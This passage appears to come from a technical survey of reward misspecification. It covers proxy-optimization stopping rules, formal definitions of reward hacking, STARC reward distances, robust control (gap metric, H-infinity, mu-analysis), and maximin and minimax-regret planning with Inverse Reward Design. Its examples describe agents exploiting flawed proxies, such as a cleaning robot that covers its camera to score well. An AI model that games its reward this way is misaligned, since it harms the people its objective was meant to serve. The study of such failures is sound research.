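That figure depends on the mixture of proxies, some of which were barely related to the true reward, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems go wrong. It also counts every drop in true reward, however slight. But the remaining 80.7% were not all successes, because a poor proxy can raise the true reward a little and then level off far below the optimum.

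The geometry of the polytope explains the rise and fall. Each reward function has a direction in which its value increases fastest. An optimizer that starts in the interior moves in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two directions is under 90°. Eventually the optimizer reaches one of the flat sides and must then move along it. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is 60°. Before the optimizer reaches the side, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If the path then turns a further 60° away from the true reward's direction, each unit adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward.

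Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop optimizing. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle $\beta$ with the proxy's direction, the least favorable true reward makes an angle $\beta+\theta$ with the path, and that reward falls when $\beta+\theta$ exceeds 90°. The optimizer should stop when the proxy's rate of increase, as a fraction of its steepest possible rate, drops below $\sin\theta$. In the example, that rate is 0.5 along the side. With $\theta = 60°$, $\sin\theta$ is 0.87, so the optimizer stops on reaching the side. If the designer were confident of 25° instead, the threshold would be 0.42 and the optimizer could continue. There is never a reason to restart after stopping, because the proxy's rate of increase only declines along a path of steepest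 ascent.

When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule, it prevented the drop in every case. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. This happened because the rule stops as soon as any candidate reward would fall, even if most would still rise. The losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small. If the true reward lies outside the angle the designer chose, the rule may give no protection.

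### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might avoid needing a stopping rule by finding a proxy that is safe to optimize to any degree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such proxies exist. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a worse combination of rooms strictly above a better one.

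The safety disappears if the robot can act at random. It could clean only the attic, or it could clean the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9), but the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards assigns every policy the same value. Unless the two rewards, as vectors, point in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, so they rank the old and new policies differently. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because there is still room for such a change. If the agent can choose from only a finite list of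 policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist.

The theorem covers even the smallest disagreement, which is also its weakness. Suppose cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic are each worth 1, but the proxy scores the kitchen at 0.99. The proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 0.5% of the time. But the owner loses only 0.005 from this mistake. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. So the theorem does not fully support their suggestion that nobody can safely optimize learned rewards, which are almost certainly hackable. Experiments by Pan and colleagues gave better evidence of actual harm. They wrote plausible proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

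*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later relaxed the definition to the one given in the first section, which counts a result as hacking only if it earns less true reward than a reference policy. The 0.99 kitchen no longer counts as hackable if, for example, the reference policy cleans rooms at random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which a proxy corrected with feedback meets this standard, meaning that its optimal policy is at least as good as the reference policy. But a proxy can meet the standard and still leave the agent far short of what it could have achieved.

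### What counts as small

A proxy can be accurate on average and still have a large error somewhere. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1 for each step of ordinary cleaning. Covering its camera has a true reward of −5 but a proxy reward of 5, because no dirt is visible. In the data used to test the proxy, the robot covers its camera once in 10,000 steps, so the average error is only 0.001. But the optimal policy for the proxy covers the camera all the time and earns a true reward of −5 per step instead of 1.

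Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue in *STARC* (2023) against judging a learned reward by its accuracy on test data, because optimization changes which states the agent visits, and the proxy may be wrong in the new ones. More data from the rare states would help. If every state and action makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that no error exceeds $\varepsilon/p$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/p$. A low enough average error therefore keeps the regret small for any given dataset with this coverage, but since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no single positive threshold works for every dataset. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved results of both kinds in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024).

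Control engineers have had a similar problem in deciding whether two plants are alike. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* compares three:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

These are transfer functions, which describe how a plant responds to inputs of different frequencies. $P_2$ is $P_1$ with two short lags added. Given a constant input, the outputs of $P_1$ and $P_2$ climb to 100 along almost the same curve, and a little sensor noise would make them very hard to tell apart. But if a controller subtracts the output from the setpoint and feeds the difference back as the input, $P_1$ settles in a few hundredths of a time unit while $P_2$ becomes unstable, because the feedback loop acts so quickly that lags of 0.025 are no longer short by comparison.

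Conversely, *Control Theory Tutorial* points out that plants that behave very differently on their own can behave almost identically with feedback. For example, $P_3$ is unstable on its own, but with the same controller it behaves almost exactly like $P_1$.

Engineers therefore needed a distance that predicts behavior with feedback. Zames and El-Sakkary proposed the gap metric, which compares the sets of input-output pairs that two plants can produce and measures, roughly, the sine of the largest angle between those sets. The ν-gap is a later variant by Vinnicombe. For plants with one input and one output it is

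$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2}}$$

as long as a further condition holds that rules out certain mismatches in stability; otherwise the distance is 1. By this measure $P_1$ and $P_2$ are 0.89 apart, close to the maximum of 1, while $P_1$ and $P_3$ are only 0.02 apart.

Each combination of a plant $P$ and a stabilizing controller $C$ has a margin $b_{P,C}$ between 0 and 1. Georgiou and Smith explain that $C$ stabilizes every plant within a distance $b$ of $P$ if and only if $b$ is less than $b_{P,C}$. For $P_1$ with the controller above, the margin is 0.71, which guarantees stability for $P_3$, well within that distance, but not for $P_2$. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) covers how engineers can estimate the distance without first building a model of each plant.

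STARC metrics serve a similar purpose for reward functions. Adding up the squared differences between two reward functions can give a misleading picture of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 can make this sum large without changing the ranking. The sum is small for a very small reward and its negative, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

Rewards can also differ by potential shaping. A designer might reward a robot for moving towards the kitchen and penalize it by the same amount, adjusted for discounting, for moving away. Over a whole run, these rewards and penalties add up to a constant that depends on where the robot starts, so they don't change which policy is best.

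A STARC metric first removes such differences, along with differences in how a reward depends on the next state that average out under the dynamics. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use in their stopping rule is one of these metrics. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a proxy $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then by the true reward $R_1$ the loss from choosing $\pi_2$ is at most

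$$U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $d$ is the distance, $J_1$ is the value according to $R_1$, and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always allows a correspondingly large loss for some pair of policies.

In experiments with 49,152 pairs of rewards on small random problems, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier metrics, EPIC and DARD. Changing the norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. Estimating the distance worked less well in a continuous environment. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, though the real distance is zero. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too noisy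 to use in the bound.

STARC distances also depend on the plant. Two rewards that are equivalent under the nominal model may rank policies differently on the real plant, so a designer whose model is slightly wrong can also misjudge the error in the objective.

The distance that a control loop tolerates depends on its controller and can be tiny. For Doyle's controller with $q$ and $\sigma$ at 10,000, $b_{P,C}$ is below 0.00005. By contrast, the STARC bound uses the same constant $U$ for every pair of policies in an environment, so choosing a different optimal policy cannot shrink the tolerance for reward errors towards zero. But $U$ may be large, and the proof requires finitely many states. In LQR, where the state can grow without limit, replacing a weight of a millionth with zero is enough to make the true cost infinite.

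## Guarantees for every model in a set

Doyle's LQG controllers failed because the design problem contained only one value for the actuator gain. Around 1980, control engineers began to design for a set of models, made up of the nominal model and every model within a stated distance of it. A controller that passes the resulting test stabilizes every plant in the set. The nominal model can therefore be inaccurate, as long as the set is wide enough to include the real plant.

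### A nominal model and a bounded error

A common way to describe such a set is multiplicative uncertainty:

$$\tilde P = (1+\Delta W)\,P$$

Here $P$ is the nominal model, written as a transfer function, and $\tilde P$ is a possible real plant. The designer chooses the weight $W$, and $\Delta$ is an unknown stable system with a gain of at most 1 at every frequency. The size of $W$ at a given frequency is therefore the largest relative error the designer allows there. Where the weight is 0.2, the real response may differ from the nominal one by up to 20%, with any phase.

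Weights usually grow with frequency, because models tend to leave out fast effects such as short delays. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, give the example of a plant with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 time units. They cover it with

$$W(s) = \frac{0.21s}{0.1s+1},$$

which allows an error of about 2% at a frequency of 0.1 and nearly 210% at very high frequencies. The resulting set contains far more than delays, since any stable error of the right size belongs to it. The larger set is easier to analyze, but a controller designed for it may be too cautious for the plants that can actually occur. They still recommend including some loosely described error in every model, because a list of uncertain parameters can't cover dynamics that nobody modeled.

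Engineers measure the size of a stable system $F$ by its H∞ norm (pronounced "H-infinity"), which is its largest amplification over all frequencies:

$$\|F\|_\infty = \max_\omega |F(i\omega)|$$

If the system has several inputs and outputs, the maximum also runs over every way of combining the inputs. The square of the norm is the largest factor by which the system can multiply the energy of a signal.

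### The small-gain theorem

According to the small-gain theorem, a loop of stable systems is stable if the H∞ norm of one full trip around it is below 1. A signal then shrinks at every frequency on each trip, so its total over all trips stays finite, like the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ….

The theorem dates from the 1960s, but Safonov and Fan recall that control theorists in 1975 still regarded it as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". In 1976, Safonov and Athans showed how to use it for stability margins.

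To apply it to an uncertain plant, an engineer redraws the feedback loop with $\Delta$ on one side and everything known on the other. With a controller $C$, the known side is $-WT$, where

$$T = \frac{PC}{1+PC}$$

is the nominal loop's response from setpoint to output. If the nominal loop is stable and $\|WT\|_\infty < 1$, the loop is stable for every $\Delta$ in the set.

For the plant $\dot x = x + u$ from the earlier sections, the gain $K = 3$ is optimal for LQR when $q = 3$. It gives $T = 3/(s+2)$, which peaks at 1.5 at zero frequency. If the relative error is at most $r$ at every frequency, the condition is $1.5\,r < 1$, so the loop tolerates every relative error below 67%. When the weight is constant like this, the margin is the reciprocal of the peak of $T$.

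The same calculation shows the weakness of Doyle's LQG controllers. With $q$ and $\sigma$ equal to 1, the size of $T$ at zero frequency is $df$, or 17.9, so the guarantee can't cover model errors above 5.6%. With both at 10,000, the size is about 10,400, and the limit falls to 0.01%. A plot of $T$, which requires only the nominal model, would have revealed the problem.

### Why it mattered that the test is exact

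The small-gain theorem shows that the condition is sufficient, and for this set it is also necessary. If $|WT|$ reaches 1 at some frequency, the set includes a $\Delta$ for which $\Delta WT = -1$ at that frequency, because $\Delta$ can have any phase. The returning wave then sustains itself. In the example, this $\Delta$ reduces the actuator gain to a third of its nominal value, so $mK = 1$, which is the limit of stability found earlier.

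In his 1996 paper, Doyle identified necessity as robust control's addition to the small-gain methods of the 1960s. A controller that fails a test that is only sufficient may still stabilize every plant in the set, but if it fails an exact test, the set contains a plant it can't stabilize. The designer can construct that plant and ask whether the real equipment could behave that way. If it could, the controller has to change, and if not, the set is too large. Doyle wrote that the emphasis on necessity led to much study of how overcautious robustness tests can be and how to make them less so. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends the necessity result, in a modified form, to errors that are nonlinear or change over time.

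An exact test still doesn't show that the set contains the real plant. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, separates the question of which errors a loop can tolerate from that of which errors to expect. Engineers can answer the first with mathematics, but to answer the second they must understand the equipment and the model's assumptions. Lehtomaki remarks that "there is no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory," and modelers rarely state the conditions under which their models are accurate.

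### Designing against an opponent

The small-gain test evaluates a finished controller. H∞ synthesis finds the best controller by the same measure, and it began with Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). LQG assumes that the designer knows the statistics of the disturbances, but Zames pointed out that often a designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for example, it may be any narrow-band signal between 20 and 20,000 Hz.

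Zames also had a mathematical reason to give up LQG's quadratic norm, which measures the typical size of the output when the input is random noise of all frequencies. When systems are connected in series, the quadratic norm of the whole can be much larger than the product of the separate norms. For example, the system $0.002/(s+0.0002)$ amplifies very slow signals tenfold and almost nothing else. Its quadratic norm is 0.1, but two copies in series have a norm of 0.71, far above the product of 0.01. The H∞ norm of a series is never larger than the product of the separate norms, which matters a great deal because feedback with an uncertain plant involves such products.

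Minimizing the H∞ norm amounts to preparing for the worst disturbance in a set. Zames wrote that minimax methods like this one "do not necessarily represent uncertainty with greater fidelity" than LQG, and that he was more concerned with handling systems in series.

The problem can be set up as a game. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $z$ a list of the signals that the designer wants to keep small. The controller tries to minimize

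$$\int_0^\infty \big(|z|^2 - \gamma^2 |w|^2\big)\,dt$$

while an imaginary opponent chooses $w$ to maximize it. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The opponent pays for the energy it uses, at a price of $\gamma^2$ per unit. If the system starts at rest and the controller can keep the total from going above zero, no disturbance gets amplified by more than $\gamma$.

For the one-state example, let the plant be $\dot x = x + u + w$ and let $z$ consist of $\sqrt3\,x$ and $u$, which gives the same cost as before. The solution is again $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is the positive solution of

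$$(1-\gamma^{-2})K^2 - 2K - 3 = 0$$

The opponent's best strategy is $w = \gamma^{-2}Kx$, which always pushes the state further from zero.

| Guaranteed bound $\gamma$ | Gain $K$ | Actual largest amplification | Tolerated model error | Average cost with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LQR) | 3.00 | 1.73 | 67% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.50 | 73% | 3.10 |
| 1.5 | 4.74 | 1.35 | 79% | 3.40 |
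| 1.1 | 12.87 | 1.09 | 92% | 7.10 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. When $\gamma \le 1$, the equation has no positive solution, and no controller can guarantee the bound.

This example is easy because the controller measures the whole state. For plants with noisy, incomplete sensors, the first general solution came in 1984, but it required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced these to two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation. A controller that achieves a given $\gamma$ exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions, $X$ and $Y$, and the largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is below $\gamma^2$. The designer tries smaller and smaller values of $\gamma$ until a condition fails.

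The controller has no more state components than the plant (including any weights), and it closely resembles an LQG controller. When $\gamma$ is very large, it becomes the LQG controller. Otherwise, its filter estimates the state as if the opponent were pushing the plant in the worst direction. Unlike an LQG filter, it also depends on the cost function, so a change of objective can change how the controller should estimate the state from its sensor readings.

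Safonov and Fan trace the game to work from 1967 and 1977 that other researchers rediscovered about ten years later.

### Errors with a structure

Suppose two rooms each have a heater, and warm air flows from the first room to the second but not back. The temperature deviations follow $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u_1$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + x_1 + u_2$, and each heater's controller is $u_i = -x_i$. Heater $i$ delivers $1+\delta_i$ times the commanded power, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are unknown and can differ. Since no air flows back to the first room, the two control loops can't destabilize each other. Both stay stable as long as each heater's relative error $|\delta_i|$ is below 200%.

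A small-gain test that ignores this structure gives a different answer. The known side of the loop, from the two errors back to the two commands, is largest at zero frequency, where it equals

$$M = -\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0\\[2pt] \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of this matrix is 0.64, so the test guarantees stability for errors up to 156%. If the engineer instead records the first heater's power in kilowatts and the second's in watts, the entry ¼ becomes 250 and the norm rises to about 250. The guarantee then covers errors only up to 0.4%, though the house has not changed.

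The unstructured test is too cautious because it allows $\Delta$ to be any two-by-two matrix, including those in which a command to the second heater also changes the output of the first. In the mixed units, an entry of only −0.004 means that every kilowatt commanded from the second heater takes four kilowatts away from the first. That fault would make the house unstable, but nobody has reason to expect it.

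Structured uncertainty limits $\Delta$ to the errors that can actually occur, such as a separate gain error for each heater. The structured singular value, written $\mu$, measures how close a loop is to instability under such errors:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest allowed } \Delta \text{ for which } \det(I-M\Delta)=0}$$

If no allowed error has this effect, $\mu$ is zero. The loop is stable for every allowed error of size up to 1 if and only if $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency. For the two rooms, $\mu$ is 0.5 whichever units the engineer uses, which gives the correct limit of 200%.

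Engineers can estimate $\mu$ by looking for the units that make the ordinary norm as small as possible. In the example, as the unit for the second heater grows, the troublesome entry shrinks towards zero and the norm approaches 0.5. Safonov and Fan report that in 1982 Doyle proved this method exact for up to three unknown blocks, if each block can have any phase. Safonov and Doyle then showed that the search for the best units is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably.

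Parameters such as masses and spring constants are harder to handle, because they are real numbers and can't have an arbitrary phase. An exercise in Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum shows the effect of ignoring this. The plant is $1/(s-a)$ and the controller is a gain of 10, so the loop is stable for every $a$ below 10. With a nominal value of 0, a test that allows errors of any phase guarantees stability only for $a$ between −10 and 10. This range leaves out plants with very negative $a$, which are the most stable of all. Computing $\mu$ exactly can take impractically long when there are many real parameters, so Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991) pay particular attention to computing upper and lower bounds in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*.

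Checking each unknown separately would be simpler, but it can be too lenient. Safonov and Fan cite a 1979 example by Doyle that showed the danger of checking a multi-loop system's margins one loop at a time.

### Performance as one more unknown

A stable loop can still perform badly. In the example with $K = 3$, suppose a constant disturbance adds to the output, and the designer requires the combined output to settle at no more than the size of the disturbance. The nominal loop meets this requirement, with the combined output settling at half the size of the disturbance. If the actuator gain can be off by up to 40%, the loop is still stable for every plant in the set. But when the gain is 60% of its nominal value, the combined output settles at 1.25 times the disturbance.

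Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, used $\mu$ to measure performance in the presence of such errors. They showed that an engineer can turn a performance requirement into a stability requirement by adding a "fictitious uncertainty", an imaginary block that feeds the output back in as a disturbance. The block can be any stable system that amplifies signals by at most 1. By the small-gain theorem and its converse, the loop is stable with every such block exactly when, without the block, it amplifies disturbances by less than 1. The performance requirement therefore holds for every plant in the set if and only if the loop is stable for every combination of real errors and imaginary block.

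Since there are now two separate blocks, this is a problem for $\mu$. When the plant has one input and one output, the test reduces to a simple formula:

$$|V S| + |W T| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency,}$$

where $S = 1-T$ is the factor by which the nominal loop multiplies an output disturbance and $V$ is a weight that expresses the requirement. A larger $V$ demands a smaller response. In the example, $V$ is 1 at zero frequency, so the first term is 0.5. The second is $0.4 \times 1.5$, or 0.6. Each is below 1, but the sum is 1.1, so the design fails. If the actuator error is at most 30%, the sum is 0.95 and the requirement at zero frequency holds for every plant in the set.

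The method works only if the engineer measures performance with the H∞ norm. Doyle explained in 1996 that the main motive for H∞ methods was robust stability, and admitted, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." The norm treats noise as if an opponent had concentrated all of it at the loop's most sensitive frequency, but most real disturbances are spread over many frequencies. Doyle wrote that this view of noise "would seem misguided" if it did not allow engineers to treat noise and model error together.

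In the table above, reducing $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.1 lowers the largest amplification from 1.50 to 1.09 but raises the average cost from 3.10 to 7.10. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average cost grows without limit. If the real disturbances are random noise, the H∞ norm is a proxy for the performance the engineer cares about, and optimizing it too far makes that performance worse, as with the proxy rewards in the previous section. By the time of Doyle's admission, researchers had found a comparable test for average performance over a set of plants, though some design questions remained open.

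### Whether this covers an unknown objective

The possible values of the imaginary block are a mathematical way of requiring that performance hold up under every disturbance. They are not possible objectives, so the block, though unknown, does not represent uncertainty about what people want. The designer has to specify the performance requirement in advance by choosing the weight $V$ and the signals to keep small.

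In the example with an actuator error of up to 30%, the design passes with $V = 1$. Suppose the people affected actually need the output to settle at no more than a quarter of the disturbance, which corresponds to $V = 4$. The first term alone is then 2, so the design fails even if the model is perfect, and passing the test with $V = 1$ did not reveal this.

The designer could instead specify a range for $V$, say from 1 to 4. A larger weight is always stricter, so it is enough to test the design with $V = 4$. If the weights depend on frequency, the designer uses the largest one at each frequency. This replaces the uncertain requirement with a single stricter one, and is a simple case of choosing for the worst objective in a set. The stricter requirement may be impossible to meet, since feedback that reduces errors at some frequencies often increases them at others. The designer also has to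 supply the range of weights, because the original method does not include one.

This approach works when people agree on which signals should be small but may disagree on how small. But if the target itself is unknown, as when a household may want 18 °C or 22 °C, the designer can treat the preferred temperature as a disturbance that no sensor measures. The controller then can't respond to it, so a one-degree change in the preferred temperature changes the error by one degree. The best the designer can do is choose a compromise in advance, such as 20 °C.

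These methods also do not help if the designer leaves out something that people value. H∞ design would at least rule out the runaway state caused by omitting $x^2$ in the previous section, because it requires stability whatever the cost function. But if the omitted quantity can go badly wrong while the loop remains stable, a design can pass every test in this section and still do serious harm. A wider set of models would not reveal the problem, because $\Delta$ changes how the plant behaves, not which signals the designer chose to keep small.

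## Choosing for the worst objective in a set

When candidate objectives differ only in how strict they are, a designer can satisfy all of them by satisfying the strictest. Reward functions often conflict, though, so that a policy that does well by one does badly by another. A designer who still wants a guarantee for every reward function in a set $\mathcal R$ can use the maximin rule:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R\in\mathcal R} J(\pi,R)$$

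The maximin policy has the highest worst-case value across the reward functions in the set. If the true reward function is in the set, the policy achieves at least that value.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain models

Because a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure, a designer with $K$ candidate reward functions can look for the occupancy measure $\mu$ that solves

$$\text{maximize } t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R_k(s,a) \ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K$$

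The conditions that make $\mu$ a possible occupancy measure are also linear, so this is a linear program, which computers solve reliably even when it is large. Adding weighted averages of the $K$ rewards to the set does not change the solution, because an average is never below the lowest of its parts. More generally, any convex set of rewards gives a convex problem. If the set is defined by separate upper and lower limits for each state and action, the worst reward function is the lower limit everywhere, so the designer has an ordinary planning problem.

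Convexity also means that a maximin policy is optimal for at least one reward function in the set, the least favorable one. A maximin agent therefore acts like an agent that is certain of a pessimistically chosen objective, except in how it breaks ties.

The worst case is harder to find when the model is uncertain, because transition probabilities multiply from step to step. Suppose a furnace lights each morning with the same unknown probability $p$, and the pipes crack if it lights on exactly one of two mornings. The probability that they crack is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so a designer who checks only the extreme values of $p$ would miss the danger. With many states and unknown probabilities, there can be many such worst cases between the extremes. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best policy for a general set of transition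 models is strongly NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that the set is rectangular, meaning that an imaginary opponent picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state, or for each state and action. A planner can then work backwards one state at a time. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that rectangular sets are the only ones that are tractable for every choice of rewards. The assumption can be very pessimistic, because real transition probabilities often depend on a few common causes and can't all take their worst values together. A designer who is uncertain about the rewards does not need to assume rectangularity.

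### The choice of zero

Values are hard to compare across reward functions because two reward functions have no common scale. Control engineers seldom face this problem. They score every model in their uncertainty set with the same cost function, so a cost of 5 means the same thing for each model.

Suppose the set contains two reward functions and the agent has two actions. Under $R_1$, action A scores 10 and B scores −5. Under $R_2$, A scores −5 and B scores 10. An agent that picks A with probability $p$ expects $15p-5$ under $R_1$ and $10-15p$ under $R_2$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p=\tfrac12$, which guarantees an expected score of 2.5 under either reward function.

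If the designer adds 10 to every score under $R_2$, B is still better than A by 15 points, so $R_2$ expresses the same preferences as before. But the agent now expects a score of $20-15p$ under $R_2$, and the expected scores under the two objectives are equal at $p=\tfrac56$. If the designer adds 15 instead, the agent always picks A and ignores $R_2$, because even the worst outcome under $R_2$ is no worse than the best under $R_1$.

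An agent that maximizes average reward does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one reward function raises the average equally for every policy. Under the maximin rule, these constants affect which reward function is the worst case, even though they carry no information about what anybody wants.

### Measuring regret instead

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, recommend a rule that removes the constants. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest:

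$$\min_\pi \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',R) - J(\pi,R)\Big]$$

A constant added to $R$ appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the regret is $15(1-p)$ under $R_1$ and $15p$ under $R_2$, so the agent picks each action half the time, whatever constant the designer adds to either reward function.

The choice still depends on the units of each reward function. If the designer multiplies every score under $R_2$ by 100, as when switching from dollars to cents, the regret under $R_2$ becomes $1500p$ and the probability of A falls to 1/101. Maximizing average reward has the same weakness. One remedy is to rescale each reward function so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. This assumes that the stakes are equal under every candidate, which is wrong if, say, one concerns the color of the walls and another a gas leak.

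Regret also depends on options that the agent never uses. Suppose the agent gains an action C, which scores −100 under $R_1$ and 25 under $R_2$. The best score under $R_2$ rises from 10 to 25, so the regret of both A and B under $R_2$ rises by 15. The minimax regret policy is now to pick B every time, while the maximin policy is still an even mixture of A and B.

Minimax regret also gives up the computational advantage. For a fixed policy, finding the reward function with the greatest regret means maximizing a convex function, and the answer can be at any corner of the set. If 50 rewards each have an upper and a lower limit, the set has $2^{50}$ corners, or about a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier's exact method solves a series of problems with one yes-or-no variable for each state and action, and works only for small problems. A faster approximation that drops the yes-or-no restriction had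 an average error well under 10% in their tests. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) also starts from the premise that the exact problem is intractable.

The extra computation led to better policies. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and gave the agent only upper and lower limits for each reward. The agent could ask whether a given reward was above some value. After the same number of questions, minimax regret policies were much closer to the true optimum than maximin policies. On average, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal policy. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to servers, the agent asked about only 12% of the state-action pairs when it used minimax regret, compared with 68% when it used maximin and chose questions in a similar way.

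### A reward and its negative

Neither rule can give useful advice if the set is too wide. Suppose it contains a reward function $R$ and its negative, $-R$. The worst-case value of a policy is then

$$\min\{J(\pi,R),\,-J(\pi,R)\} = -|J(\pi,R)|$$

This is never above zero, so the maximin agent looks for a policy that scores exactly zero. If the designer has assigned zero to doing nothing, the agent does nothing. In the earlier example, action A is worth 15 more than B under $R_1$ and 15 less under $R_2$. If the designer scores both actions relative to one of them, the two reward functions become negatives of each other, and the agent always picks the action used as the baseline.

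The minimax regret agent does act, but its choice is no better informed. It minimizes its maximum regret by choosing a policy whose value under $R$ is halfway between the best and worst possible values, so it does only as well on average as an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the best policy and the worst.

A maximin agent can get stuck on its default policy even if no candidate objective is the exact negative of another. This happens when the default scores zero under every candidate and each alternative scores below zero under at least one. A set wide enough to cover all the ways people might disagree could easily meet this condition. To be useful, the set has to include some information about which departures from the default are improvements.

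### Treating the stated reward as evidence

One source of such information is the reward function that the designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not penalize because she never thought of it.

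The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behavior in the environments they have in mind. The true reward is $w^*\!\cdot\phi$, where the features $\phi$ might count the steps a robot takes on each kind of terrain and the weights $w^*$ give the value of each step. The probability of writing a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

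where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature counts of a robot that follows the proxy on the training maps. A larger $\beta$ means a more skillful designer. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability distribution over the true weights. No training map contained lava, so its count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the stated reward reveals nothing about the weight on lava. The robot should consider large penalties and large bonuses as likely as it did before it saw the proxy.

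This uncertainty does not help a robot that maximizes average reward. Suppose the possible weights for a step on lava are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a detour reduces the reward by 0.2. The average weight is zero, so the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the distribution and plan for the worst of them, which makes the robot take the detour.

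They tested the method on four versions of a grid-map problem. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had ignored it when writing the reward. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one read "grass" and the other read "target". In both of these simple versions, the method reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally did not.

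The remaining versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to samples of these numbers, the method worked almost as well as before. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and wrote the proxy for those labels. The labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, so the method had to find a linear reward that matched the robot's behavior and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

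The researchers also had to choose a zero point for the features. If they set the features of one of two actions to zero, a cautious robot would always choose that action unless the other was better under every sampled weight. They compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average features on the training maps, and a quantity that reflects how much reward each map offers. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expected the best reference point to vary from case to case.

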